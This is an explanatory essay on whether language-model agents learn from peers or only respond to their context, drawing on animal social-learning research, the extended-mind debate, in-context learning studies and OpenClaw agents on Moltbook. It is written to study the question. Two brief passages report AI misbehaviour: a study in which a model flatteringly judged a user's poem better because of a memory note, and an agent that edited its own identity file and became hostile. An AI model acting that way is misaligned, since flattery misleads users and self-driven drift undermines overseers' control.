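# Whether language-model agents learn from each other or only respond to their context

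## What it means for one agent to learn from another

Social learning is learning that comes partly from other individuals, or from things they have made or left behind. Biologists and psychologists have studied it in animals for more than a century. Computer scientists now ask whether it occurs in language-model agents, which are language models together with the software that builds their input, runs their tools and stores their files. These agents often work in groups and read one another's messages, and a message may change how an agent behaves. The agent may have kept something from the message, or the change may last only while the message remains in the model's input, but the two cases look the same until the message is removed.

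### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text, most of it by human writers. According to *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024), GPT-3, a model from 2020, went through more than 200 billion tokens, while an average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million. The paper describes this training as a kind of imitation, so in a loose sense every language model has learned socially from people before it meets another agent. What an agent picks up later is a separate matter, because the weights normally stay fixed after training, however many questions the model answers.

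Only the input changes from one answer to the next. The context window is all the text a model can use to produce one output, and text outside it has no influence on that output, however recently the model processed it. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because its software sends the earlier turns again with each new question. An agent's software does much the same with more text. It fills the window with standing instructions, tool descriptions, often an identity file (stored text describing who the agent is and how it should behave), and new material such as a message from a peer. A session is a period of activity that ends when the software discards this running context.

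Persistent memory is stored text or data that survives a session and can return in a later context window. The simplest kind is a file of notes. Another is a skill file, a written procedure that an agent reads when it does a certain task and that someone can revise or copy. *When Interpretations Persist* (2026) cites several systems that store and retrieve such material, including MemGPT and ReasoningBank, and notes that recent work treats creating, retrieving and managing memories as separate design problems. The separation matters here because a stored note cannot affect what the model writes until it is retrieved into a context window. Retrieved notes may also be wrong. The paper points to StreamBench, a test in which an agent's own earlier experience helped or hurt its later performance depending on whether that experience was correct.

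In-context learning is an improvement at a task that comes from examples or information in the context window, without any change to the model's weights. In-context conditioning is a change in output that lasts only as long as the text that caused it is in the window. A model that can solve a puzzle only while a hint is in its context shows both. Researchers disagree about whether a change that exists only as text counts as learning.

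### Social learning in animals

The standard definition of social learning, from Heyes (1994) in *Social Learning in Animals*, is "learning that is influenced by observation of, or interaction with, another animal" or its products. Products include scent marks and diggings, so the other animal need not be present. Kendal's version, in *Social Learning and Teaching Overview*, replaces "influenced" with "facilitated", which excludes cases where a companion hinders learning.

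Both versions depend on the meaning of "learning", which Heyes takes from the general theory of how animals learn. An animal learns when a specific experience at one time, t₁, causes a change in it that shows in its behaviour at a later time, t₂. In her example, rats are more likely to eat a new food if other rats have marked it with their scent. If this preference disappeared as soon as the scent did, Heyes observes, it would not conventionally count as learning, because the other rats' products would affect the animal only while physically present. If the rat still preferred the food after every trace of the marks had gone, it would have learned.

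An agent can learn from another without copying it. In one experiment that Heyes discusses, a rhesus monkey watched another monkey lift one of two objects to look for food. The observer then tended to lift the same object if the first monkey had found food, and the other object if it had not. By the same reasoning, an agent that reads about a peer's failed attempt and then avoids that method has learned from the peer, although the two now behave differently. Similar behaviour is therefore a poor sign of social learning, and several other processes also produce it.

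One is social facilitation, in which the mere presence of a companion makes an animal more likely to do something it can already do, whether or not the companion is doing it. Kendal's example is birdsong. She places social facilitation among the simplest social processes, which affect when an animal performs a behaviour but don't change the behaviour itself. By Heyes's criterion, it becomes learning only if some change lasts after the companion leaves. A comparable case would be an agent that writes longer answers when its instructions mention an audience of other agents and goes back to short ones when they don't.

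Others can also draw attention to a place (local enhancement) or to a kind of object (stimulus enhancement). British birds came to peck open milk bottles for the cream, and Kendal's explanation is that tops opened by other birds drew newcomers to the bottles. The newcomers then worked out the pecking for themselves. Similarly, an agent might follow a link in a peer's message and learn a method from the documentation it leads to. Under Heyes's broad definition this is still social learning if the change lasts, but it would be misleading to say that the peer taught the method, because the peer only supplied the link.

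When researchers only observe a population, the hardest case to distinguish from social learning is individuals learning separately from the same source. *Identifying Social Learning in Animal Populations* lists genetic differences and individual learning in different environments as rival explanations for behaviour that looks like local culture. Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, agree that a difference between populations is not enough to show a cultural cause. The problem is worse for language-model agents, because two of them may run on the same weights, receive the same instructions and read the same web page. They would then often agree even if they had never interacted.

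Biologists test whether animals learn from each other by using a control group that has no demonstrator to watch. Whiten and Rutz describe an experiment with a box that releases food only after a two-step procedure. In a baseline period with no trained animal present, no chimpanzee got the food out. The researchers then trained animals in two groups, using a different procedure for each group, and each procedure spread in the group where it had started. A shared environment cannot easily explain that pattern. The equivalent for language-model agents is a solo control, an agent or population with the same resources but no access to peers.

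### From a definition to a measurement

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a working definition of learning for language-model agents. They write that learning in the functional sense requires a lasting change in an agent's behavior "attributable to information received from another agent". "Lasting" excludes facilitation and in-context conditioning, "attributable" excludes whatever the agent would have picked up anyway, and "information" excludes the mere presence of other agents. Dube and colleagues doubt that the agents on Moltbook meet this standard for the posts they read there, and they propose testing this by giving agents storage that carries such posts into memory.

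The definition sets no minimum duration, but a session is a convenient unit because its end clears the running context. Let B be a measure of behaviour, such as the share of tasks an agent solves. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns agents to receive a peer's message or not. This setup gives two quantities.

- Immediate effect = B with the message in context − B without it, in the same session.
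- Retained effect = B of the agents that once had the message − B of those that never had it, some sessions later, with the message absent from both groups' input.

A third measurement repeats the later comparison after the experimenter erases both groups' stored memory. Any part of the retained effect that disappears was held in that memory.

Measuring even the immediate effect of a message depends on what the agent receives in the comparison condition. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), agents that disagreed with a peer received one of four versions of the incoming message: the peer's full response, its final answer only, its reasoning without the answer, or a message with no peer content that invited reflection. Most of the influence came from the reasoning. Labelling the same text as the receiving agent's own changed its influence far more than moving it to another position did. A control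 message should therefore match the peer's message in length and form, because otherwise part of the measured effect may come from a second chance to think. These comparisons measure influence while the message is present and don't show whether it lasts after the message is removed.

To find out whether one animal has learned from another, researchers usually test the observer alone. The great tit experiments in *Environmental harshness does not affect the propensity for social learning* are a strict example. The researchers removed the demonstrator before the test and counted trials only up to the first item a bird sampled, so that trial and error could not affect the result. Birds that had seen a demonstrator were more likely to approach and handle the task, but they did not copy the correct choice more often than expected by chance. With a looser test, researchers could have mistaken the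 extra activity for learning.

To illustrate the measurements with invented numbers, suppose agents must repair a certain kind of damaged file, and a peer's tip names a setting that usually works. Agents that never receive the tip succeed 20% of the time in every session.

| Success of agents that received the tip (invented figures) | Nothing kept | Something kept |
|---|---|---|
| First session, tip in context | 80% | 80% |
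| Next session, tip absent | 20% | 70% |
| Next session, tip absent and memory blanked | 20% | 20% |

The immediate effect is 60 percentage points in both columns, so an observer who measured only that could not tell the two cases apart. In the "nothing kept" column the retained effect is zero, as expected from in-context conditioning. The same result could also arise if the agent had saved the tip but the software had failed to retrieve it. Checking the memory files would show which had happened. Hillier and colleagues describe a real case of this pattern in navigation agents that were not language models. The agents did well while an expert was there to follow and failed once it was gone. Their designers overcame the failure with a combination of measures, including giving the agents a memory and having the expert drop out during training.

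In the "something kept" column, the retained effect is 50 points, five sixths of the immediate effect. It disappears when the memory is wiped, so the stored memory held it. If success had stayed at 70% after the wipe, either the change would have been stored somewhere else or the experimenter would have missed a copy of the memory.

The comparison group is needed to separate the effect of the tip from the effect of practice. If the agents without the tip improved by practice to 40% in the next session, 70% would represent a retained effect of only 30 points, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute another 20 points to the peer. A retained effect also does not show how it came about. The agent may have written down the tip, or it may have used the tip, succeeded, and written down its own successful procedure. Heyes reports a similar mixture in thirsty rats that had watched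 another rat press a lever for water. They learned to press it in fewer trials than rats that had not watched, but probably would not have kept pressing reliably without the water. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the tip by supplying it in a session where the agent cannot try the task.

A retained effect of zero is ambiguous because the agent may have changed in ways that nobody measured. Heyes notes that experience sometimes leaves an animal's response to a stimulus unchanged and alters only how fast the animal later learns something new about that stimulus. Similarly, an agent that still fails at the damaged files might need fewer attempts to find the right setting.

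### Where the change can sit

A change that begins with a peer's message can be held in the context, the stored memory, the weights or a shared record. It disappears from the context when the session ends, but in stored memory it lasts until someone blanks or replaces the files. A change in stored memory can also be transferred through a memory transplant, in which an experimenter gives one agent's stored memory to another. If the second agent then shows the new behaviour, the change was held in the files.

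A model's weights change only through further training, for instance on text that other agents have produced. The change remains when a new session starts or the agent's memory is emptied, and undoing it requires restoring the earlier weights or training the model again.

A shared record is text or other traces outside any single agent that many agents read and add to, such as a forum or a common store of code. It is easy to confuse with private memory, because an agent whose own files are blank may return to the forum, find the peer's tip still posted there and perform as well as before. Dube and colleagues compare such a stream of posts to a distributed external memory. The scent marks on the rats' food also served as an external memory. To measure the retained effect, an experimenter must therefore cut off the agent's access to the record or remove the message from it. Otherwise the agent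 can still read the message, and the experiment measures the immediate effect again.

### Learning from a peer and learning about a peer

An agent that learns from a peer acquires something it can use when the peer is gone, such as the setting that repairs a file. This differs from learning about the peer, for example that the peer's answers on a certain subject tend to be right. Such knowledge can last just as long, but it is useful only when the agent is choosing whom to consult or deciding how far to trust a message.

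*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) offers a clear case. Six agents answered questions from HotpotQA, where each question comes with two passages of evidence and several irrelevant ones. Two agents each held a passage of evidence, the other four each held an irrelevant one, and none knew which was which. In each of three rounds, a statistical routine outside the language model chose one of the six for each agent to consult. The agent read that peer's latest answer and revised its own. The routine kept figures for each pair of reader and peer, and updated them based on the quality of the reader's revised answer. After 40 questions, the researchers started a second block of 40 with the saved figures (warm), with none (cold), or with the figures reassigned to different peers (shuffled).

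Warm agents consulted other holders of evidence more often than cold agents did. The difference was 4.9 percentage points of all choices with the model Qwen3-32B and 4.1 points with Gemma-4-31B-it, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The saved figures thus had a lasting effect on whom the agents consulted, but the warm agents' final answers were not measurably better. On a 100-point scale of word overlap with the correct answer, they differed from the cold agents' answers by −1.3 and +0.2 points, and both intervals included zero. With twelve paired runs per model, the experiment could have missed a small gain or loss.

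The shuffled condition tests whether it mattered which peer the figures belonged to. It did with Qwen3-32B, where warm agents came closer than shuffled ones to the best choice of peer in hindsight. With Gemma-4-31B-it the difference was uncertain. The shuffle was also incomplete, since about a third of the records on evidence holders were assigned to an evidence holder again. With Gemma-4-31B-it, the warm agents' lead over cold agents in choosing evidence holders, counting choices of themselves, shrank from 9.6 points in the first half of the block to 2.2 in the second. This need not mean that the warm agents had lost anything, because the cold agents were building up figures of their own throughout.

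This result only loosely fits Dube and colleagues' definition. The change lasted and concerned peers, but the figures came from an evaluator that compared answers with the correct ones, not from a peer. An agent that faced the next question alone could not use the figures.

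## Arguments over whether change held in text counts as learning

Some researchers would deny that a language-model agent has learned anything even if it saves a peer's tip in a file and uses it for weeks. Their argument builds on the view that the model inside the agent is stateless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language models this way because "every inference call begins from scratch".

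1. Learning is a lasting change in the learner.
2. The learner is the language model.
3. Using a language model leaves its weights unchanged.

It follows that an agent does not learn by reading its peers' messages.

The premise about weights is the safest of the three. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents a system that stores an agent's experience as skills outside the model, explains that most developers deploy models with fixed weights because constant retraining is costly and complex. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, write the premise as θₜ = θ₀, meaning that the weights after t sessions are the same as the weights at the start. They call the consequence the frozen novice problem, because the notes accumulate while the model that uses them doesn't change. They accept that the notes may greatly improve the agent's performance.

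### Functional definitions of learning

Psychologists have no agreed definition of learning. An influential textbook by Domjan defines it as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour. De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors (2013), in *What is learning?*, call such definitions mechanistic because they place learning inside the organism. They propose a functional definition instead, in which learning is a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as a recurring sound or food that follows a lever press. Being startled by a single loud bang therefore does not count as learning. The definition does not mention stored information or require the change to be an improvement.

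The definition also sets no minimum duration, and the regularity may be in the present environment as well as the past one. Suppose a model reads ten labelled film reviews and then labels an eleventh in the same way. This seems to qualify as learning if the pairing of reviews with labels caused the change, even though the effect ends when the examples leave the context window. De Houwer and colleagues wrote about living organisms, but De Houwer and Hughes have since extended the definition to other systems, however they store information, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*.

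A single message from a peer is harder to classify. People learn from what others tell them, so someone who hears that a shock will follow a light may come to fear the light. De Houwer and colleagues point out that the pairing of the words "light" and "shock" cannot explain this, because "a light will not be followed by a shock" pairs the same words and has a very different effect. They suggest that earlier experience with language makes the sentence effective, and they call such cases moderated learning. In an agent, the model's training would correspond to that earlier experience, so an agent that acts on a peer's tip could be learning by instruction. De Houwer and colleagues' account of conditioning excludes priming, in which one stimulus alters the response to the next. The agent that writes longer answers whenever its instructions mention an audience looks more like a case of priming.

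The functional definition thus gives grounds for rejecting the premise that learning must last, but rejecting it achieves little. Some in-context conditioning then counts as learning, and a researcher who wants to know whether peers have a lasting effect on an agent must still measure duration. De Houwer and colleagues' main objection to mechanistic definitions is that changes inside an animal are hard to verify. This objection is weaker for agents, because an experimenter can compare an agent's weights and files byte by byte before and after a conversation. It seems better to keep the requirement of a lasting change for agents, as Dube and colleagues do, and to ask what has to change. The end of a session remains a convenient cut-off for what counts as lasting.

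### Otto's notebook

The premise that the learner is the model sets a boundary around the learner, and philosophers have argued about a similar boundary around the human mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe two people going to an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to know. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. The example relies on what philosophers call the parity principle, which holds that a process in the world is part of the cognitive process if it would count as cognitive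 when done in the head.

"The Extended Mind" adds a Twin Otto, identical to Otto in body, whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street, so he walks there. Two agents that run on the same weights with different files are in a similar position, because only the files can explain why they act differently. The essay is about belief, so applying it to learning takes another step. If gaining a lasting belief is a way of learning, and the notebook holds the belief, then writing the entry is part of how Otto learns.

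Clark and Chalmers limit which external records count as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it is a constant in his life, he can easily consult it, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, though they regard this last condition as arguable. An identity file easily meets the first two conditions because the software loads it into every context window. A large collection of notes meets them only if the software reliably finds the right note, and the model may still disregard a note it retrieves. A public forum would usually do worse, and Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people.

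Clark and Chalmers answer several objections themselves. One is that Otto's notebook could be stolen, and they reply that a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Another is that Otto has to read his entries, whereas Inga simply remembers. They reply that calling his reading perception of something outside his mind assumes the point at issue. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, raise two further objections. The first is that Clark and Chalmers commit a "coupling-constitution fallacy" by inferring that an object is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. The second is that cognitive states must have content of their own, while writing in a notebook has meaning only because people give it one. If a sceptic applies this second objection to agents, it may rule out the model as well as the file. Whether a model's internal states have content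 of their own is an open question, and if they don't, the model is no better a candidate for the learner than the file.

Other critics stress how much human memory differs from a notebook. Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) takes the view literally, as a claim that things in the environment are parts of human cognitive states. Rowlands replies that critics who argue from such differences have misread the parity principle as a test of similarity. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, objects that the story treats Inga's memory as already a kind of notebook, when remembering might be better understood as something a person does. This objection is serious for people but matters less for agents, whose memory is a store of text that software searches in a separate step.

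The debate about Otto remains open, but the sceptical argument about agents has a simpler weakness. Its premise treats the model alone as the learner, while its conclusion is about the agent, which by definition includes the software and the stored files. If "the learner" means the model, the argument shows only that the model has not learned, which hardly anyone who builds these systems disputes. If it means the agent, the premise is false wherever the files help produce the behaviour.

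The boundary around an agent can also be too wide. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person could in principle play the notebook's role, given enough trust, reliance and access. If an agent's regular adviser counted as part of the agent, the adviser's tips would no longer come from someone else, so learning from them would not be social learning. An experimenter therefore has to set the boundary in advance, most naturally around the model, its software and its private files.

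### What a model does with examples in its context

The name "in-context learning" does not settle whether the process is learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines it as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, which assumes that it is. In about 2022 and 2023, researchers asked what the process consists of, and two accounts from that period still frame the discussion.

Xie and colleagues described it in 2022 as implicit Bayesian inference. Training text comes from many hidden tasks or topics, and a model that predicts such text well must work out which one it is dealing with. Examples in the context supply evidence, and the prediction averages over the possibilities:

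p(answer | context, question) = Σ over tasks of p(answer | task, question) × p(task | context)

On this account, the examples change how probable each task is given the context, and the model's ability to do each task comes from training. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a model trained on a mixture of tasks can identify the right one from a modest number of examples. They concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

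Von Oswald and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights in small steps that reduce error. A simple case is predicting a number y from a list of numbers x by the rule y = w·x, where w is unknown. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η to reduce half the squared error, summed over the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) in the prompt, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. A simplified, linear form of attention, the operation with which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, can compute the same sum. The network can therefore behave as if it had trained a small model on the examples. However, the small model's w exists only during the computation, and no stored weight changes. Xu and colleagues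 describe this implicit update as ephemeral and note that the competence disappears when the examples are removed.

Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones often did little harm to accuracy, which cast doubt on how much models took from the examples. The examples still showed the model what the inputs looked like and which labels were available, and apparently it needed little else. De Houwer and colleagues discuss the same kind of control for a dog that salivates at a light after the light has repeatedly preceded food. To find out whether the pairing matters, an experimenter presents the light and food just as often but unpaired. Random labels similarly break the pairing between inputs and labels in a model's examples. If accuracy stays the same, that pairing did not cause the improvement.

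### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has examined how well models learn from context when prior knowledge helps little. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) starts from a definition from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. A learner has learned a task if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases is no more than ε. In de Wynter's version, this must hold even when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. The definition doesn't require a particular mechanism, so a model with fixed weights and examples in its prompt can satisfy it.

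Experiments are needed to determine whether models satisfy it. De Wynter gave four models, including GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, nine tasks, such as finding a pattern in an artificial string and checking a path through a maze. Each prompt contained up to 100 examples, and the test cases came from distributions increasingly different from that of the examples. Each model made 1.89 million predictions.

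In de Wynter's tests, average accuracy rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100. With many examples, instructions made of random words worked nearly as well as sensible ones, so the models were taking something from the examples themselves. But the best average accuracy was 94% on pattern matching and only 63% on one of the maze tasks, although the same simple class of machine can solve both. Accuracy fell as the test cases differed more from the examples, most steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In a further test with GPT-4o, examples that all carried the negative label produced average accuracy as high as normal examples or higher, which is similar to Min and colleagues' result. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning but a weak one in practice.

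That verdict depends partly on the definition, because textbook PAC learning draws test cases from the same distribution as the examples. It also rests on single calls to models from 2023 and 2024 and excludes reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but remain brittle. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent could pick up from a peer.

Reversing the labels, so that the examples mark positive reviews as negative, is a harder test than randomising them. A model that relies on patterns memorised in training will give the wrong answers. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reversed the labels in eight sentiment and topic classification datasets and found that models often switched between memorised patterns and the rule in the examples. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently kept to the memorised pattern, while large ones often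 followed the new rule. Min and colleagues' finding therefore does not show that models cannot use the labels.

A model's training data also affects whether it infers a new task or falls back on a familiar one. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions. Networks trained on a narrow range of functions learned from context only within that range, while those trained on a more diverse set found a solution that worked for the whole space of tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a related sequence in kernel methods, which are simpler than neural networks and predict from fixed measures of similarity. As the training data grew, these methods first learned the average training task, then approximated a solution that worked on unseen tasks, and finally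 memorised the training tasks. More training data of the same kind therefore does not necessarily make a system better at learning from context. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that in-context learning fails on tasks wholly unrelated to those in training. According to *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), training on a distribution with more rare cases helps a model choose the right task but hurts generalisation when data are limited.

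A model may identify a task it already knows or learn a new one, depending on the model and the task. This complicates experiments on learning from peers, because a tip that names a well-known method may only prompt a model to use a skill it already had. To show that the information came from the peer, the experimenter needs a tip whose content could not have come from training, such as an arbitrary setting invented for the experiment.

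### Persistent memory as delayed conditioning

A second sceptical argument is that if reading a message isn't learning, saving it to a file and rereading it later isn't either. A stored note has no effect until it returns to a context window, where it acts like any other text, so on this view persistent memory is only delayed in-context conditioning.

Xu and colleagues compare stored text to a diary. Someone who writes down a lesson can use it only if they consult the diary and the situation is similar enough to remind them of it, but once they have internalised the lesson, they can use it in any situation. Xu and colleagues call the stored text a memo and reserve "internalized memory" for a durable change in the state that processes future inputs, such as the weights.

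They also give a mathematical account of what a memo may fail to do. Suppose a field has k basic concepts, so that there are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the agent must answer questions that combine two concepts. It has stored the answers for n pairs and gets those right. On every other pair, the model reads whatever examples it retrieves and is right at most a fraction ᾱ of the time. Overall accuracy cannot then exceed

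n/N + (1 − n/N) × ᾱ

With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs. If ᾱ, the agent's average accuracy on pairs without stored answers, is 0.6 and the target is 90%, the agent needs at least 143 stored answers. With 40 concepts it needs 585 out of 780. The requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts, while a system that learned the rule for combining them in its weights might need far fewer examples. But if the model can work out the rule from its notes, ᾱ reaches the target and the disadvantage of relying on notes disappears. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they report no experiment on leading models with matched computing resources. It is unknown how often agents meet the theorem's condition for notes to fall short.

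The delay alone can't disqualify the file, because Inga's memory also affects her behaviour only when something calls it up. A stronger reply to the sceptic is that the agent may choose which of many messages to record, extract a general rule from them and apply it to a case that none of them mentioned. People call this learning when a student does it with a notebook. *Memento-Skills* calls the accumulation of such experience with fixed weights "deployment-time learning". In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with an external memory received verdicts on its work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that retrieved from an unchanging store, and it solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. These gains show that the contents of the memory mattered, but not whether the agent had abstracted anything, since a store of corrected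 answers could also raise success on similar tasks.

Applying a note to a new case is not enough to show abstraction. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), the model Opus-4.8 had to say which of two poems was better, knowing that the user had written one of them. It chose the user's poem in none of 40 replies without memory, and in 26 of 40 with a note in memory. One note recorded that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling picked apart, and with that note the model chose the user's poem all four times. The note did not mention poetry. The model extended it from knitting to poems when reading it, and this made the model's judgement worse.

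### Telling a copied note from an abstracted one

An agent can therefore generalise when it writes a note or when it reads one, and only generalising during writing is evidence that it drew a lesson from its peers' messages before storing them. Xu and colleagues recall a finding about physics students that suggests a test for this. Novices sort problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts sort them by the principle involved. Suppose a peer reports that it repaired a file called sales_march, whose header was missing, by switching off strict checking. A copied note would repeat the report, while an abstracted note would give the rule that strict checking should be switched off when the header is missing.

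| New case (invented) | Expected with a copied note | Expected with an abstracted note |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory file, header missing | Agent often fails to use the setting | Agent uses the setting |
| File called sales_april, header intact, different fault | Agent often uses the setting wrongly | Agent leaves the setting alone |

A capable model could still pass both tests with a copied note by working out the principle as it reads. An experimenter can check this by giving one group of agents the peer's original message as their stored note and another group a note that an agent wrote from that message, using the same model and notes of similar length. If the group with the rewritten note does better on new cases, the rewriting helped.

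The content of the files offers further evidence. If several peers each describe one repair and none states the general rule behind them, a note that states the rule correctly cannot be a copy of any single message. Researchers can also test whether an agent selects what it keeps by giving it a mix of true and false tips to try. If it keeps the true tips more often than chance would predict, it has done more than store its input.

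### What depends on the definition

A researcher who counts only changes in weights as learning will test an agent without the peer's message or its own notes. One who treats the notes as part of the agent will withhold only the message. The same experiment can include both tests. In the invented example of the damaged files, where the advantage disappeared when the agents' memory was removed, the first researcher would report no learning and the second a retained effect of 50 points, though they would agree on every figure. Xu and colleagues propose a similar benchmark that would score agents with and without their acquired notes.

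The practical consequences depend on where the change is stored, whether or not it counts as learning. For example, an agent that has saved a false tip from a peer may keep making the same mistake until somebody corrects the file.

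## What the agents' software keeps between sessions

Reading an agent's software and stored files can identify the routes by which a peer's message could affect a later session. Without such a route, the message cannot have a retained effect, but finding one does not show how often agents use it or whether the retrieved text changes their behaviour. Inspection can therefore rule out learning more firmly than it can confirm it, and its results apply only to the software version and settings inspected.

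### One OpenClaw agent in February 2026

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, which connects a language model to tools and a folder of text files. Dube and colleagues examined the configuration of one such agent, Corvus, and the design of OpenClaw version 2026.2.2, released on 4 February 2026.

An OpenClaw agent checks Moltbook only when a timer starts it, every 30 minutes to 4 hours. OpenClaw calls this a heartbeat. The software first downloads the current behavioural instructions from Moltbook's website, which include "upvote generously" and put engagement ahead of writing new posts. The agent then browses the feed and responds, upvotes, comments and posts, in that order of priority. According to Dube and colleagues, the software discards the session's context at the end of the cycle.

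For each output, the software assembles the context window in a fixed order.

| Text, in order | Approximate tokens | Share of the fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | 9,600 | 38% |
| Descriptions of the tools | 8,000 | 32% |
| Seven configuration files | 3,430 | 14% |
| State of the agent's activity on Moltbook | 3,750 | 15% |
| Instructions downloaded from Moltbook | 500 | 2% |

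The agents' configuration files include two identity files, SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md, as well as AGENTS.md, which holds working rules, and MEMORY.md, which holds long-term notes. An agent's context contains about 25,300 tokens before it sees any post, not counting session history, which adds 2,000 or more. A 200-token post therefore makes up less than 0.8% of the context.

Dube and colleagues distinguish three levels of memory in this version:

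- The session context lasts only until the software discards it.
- Daily notes are dated files, to which the agent adds something only by a deliberate act.
- MEMORY.md is a curated file for the long term.

Posts from the feed enter only the session context. Even a saved note may not load in full, because the software first shortens any configuration file longer than 20,000 characters.

A post that an agent reads but does not write down cannot affect a later session. Suppose two copies of Corvus run the same session, but only one sees a certain post. Neither copy writes anything, and the software discards both contexts. In the next session, the copies have the same weights, files and newly downloaded text. The model's output depends only on these and on random sampling, so both copies have the same probability of producing any given reply.

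The argument fails if the post left a trace anywhere the software later reads. If one copy of the agent commented on the post, the comment stays on Moltbook, and a notification may bring it back into the context window along with someone's reply. The post then affects the agent through the shared record. The text describing the agent's activity on Moltbook could also carry a trace. "Writing down" therefore has to include every trace that can re-enter the context window, even those outside the memory files.

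### When a session ends

The argument also depends on when the software discards the context, and sources differ on this. A version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) from 16 January, shortly before the release that Dube and colleagues studied, describes heartbeats as turns within the agent's main session. Later, undated OpenClaw documentation describes an option to start a new session for each heartbeat, which avoids sending the full conversation history every time. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran version 2026.4.12 and describe a session that continues from one wake-up to the next.

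In a persistent session, a post stays in the context until the window fills and the software replaces older material with a summary, which is called compaction. Most of Wilson and colleagues' agents had a window of 200,000 tokens. If about 25,000 tokens were fixed text and each wake-up added 5,000 (an invented figure), the window would fill after 35 wake-ups, or nearly twelve hours on the study's 20-minute schedule. Until then, the agent could act on a post from that morning without having saved it. The post might also survive in the summary. An older, undated page, OpenClaw's *Memory*, also describes an automatic step before compaction that lets the agent save material to its files.

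An agent whose software keeps its context between wake-ups has had one long session, so its use of the morning's post is still in-context conditioning. A researcher who counted every wake-up as a new session would mistake it for a retained effect. The finding that the post has no later influence on Corvus therefore holds if the software discards the context and no trace remains. It is uncertain how many agents on Moltbook had their context discarded in February 2026, because the setting can differ between agents.

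### What the inspection leaves open

Dube and colleagues acknowledge that they inspected only one agent, Corvus. OpenClaw agents share a template, but their owners can give them different models and much longer identity or memory files, so Corvus's token counts are only a rough guide to those of other agents.

A text's share of the tokens also doesn't measure its influence. Corvus's two identity files contain 710 tokens, under 3% of the fixed text, yet Dube and colleagues treat them as a major influence on what agents write. The tool descriptions are eleven times as long and presumably matter far less to an agent's opinions. Dube and colleagues point to the files' position, since models tend to give text at the start of the context more weight than text in the middle. But a newly fetched post enters near the end, so this tendency does not show that the model gives it little weight. A short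 post can also determine most of a reply, for instance when it contains a question.

Dube and colleagues also did not remove a file to see what changed. They predict that shortening SOUL.md, or rotating its contents between sessions, would make agents write less about themselves, but they did not test this. They explain the agents' behaviour by matching features of the software to patterns in the posts, but other causes could produce the same patterns.

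The largest gap concerns what agents choose to save. By Dube and colleagues' own description, the software does not save posts automatically, but an agent can still put them in its daily notes. This does not support their claim, made at one point, that the memory design precludes learning from posts. The default AGENTS.md for version 2026.4.12, which Wilson and colleagues reprint, instructs agents to write down anything worth remembering, to record lessons in AGENTS.md, TOOLS.md or the relevant skill file, and to use a heartbeat every few days to move the best of the daily notes into MEMORY.md. An agent that followed these instructions could note a useful post and move it into its long-term file within days.

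The identity file is another possible route. The default SOUL.md of April 2026 describes the agent's files as its memory and encourages the agent to update them. An agent that rewrote its SOUL.md after reading what its peers wrote would load the new version into every later context window. Wilson and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an agent that could edit this file drifted in personality and became hostile. They did not let their own agents edit it.

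To measure how much information passes through these routes, researchers would have to compare many agents' files with the posts those agents had read. The absence of automatic saving does not show how much passes through, but it does mean that a claim of lasting peer influence needs evidence of a saved trace.

### A study that changed the files

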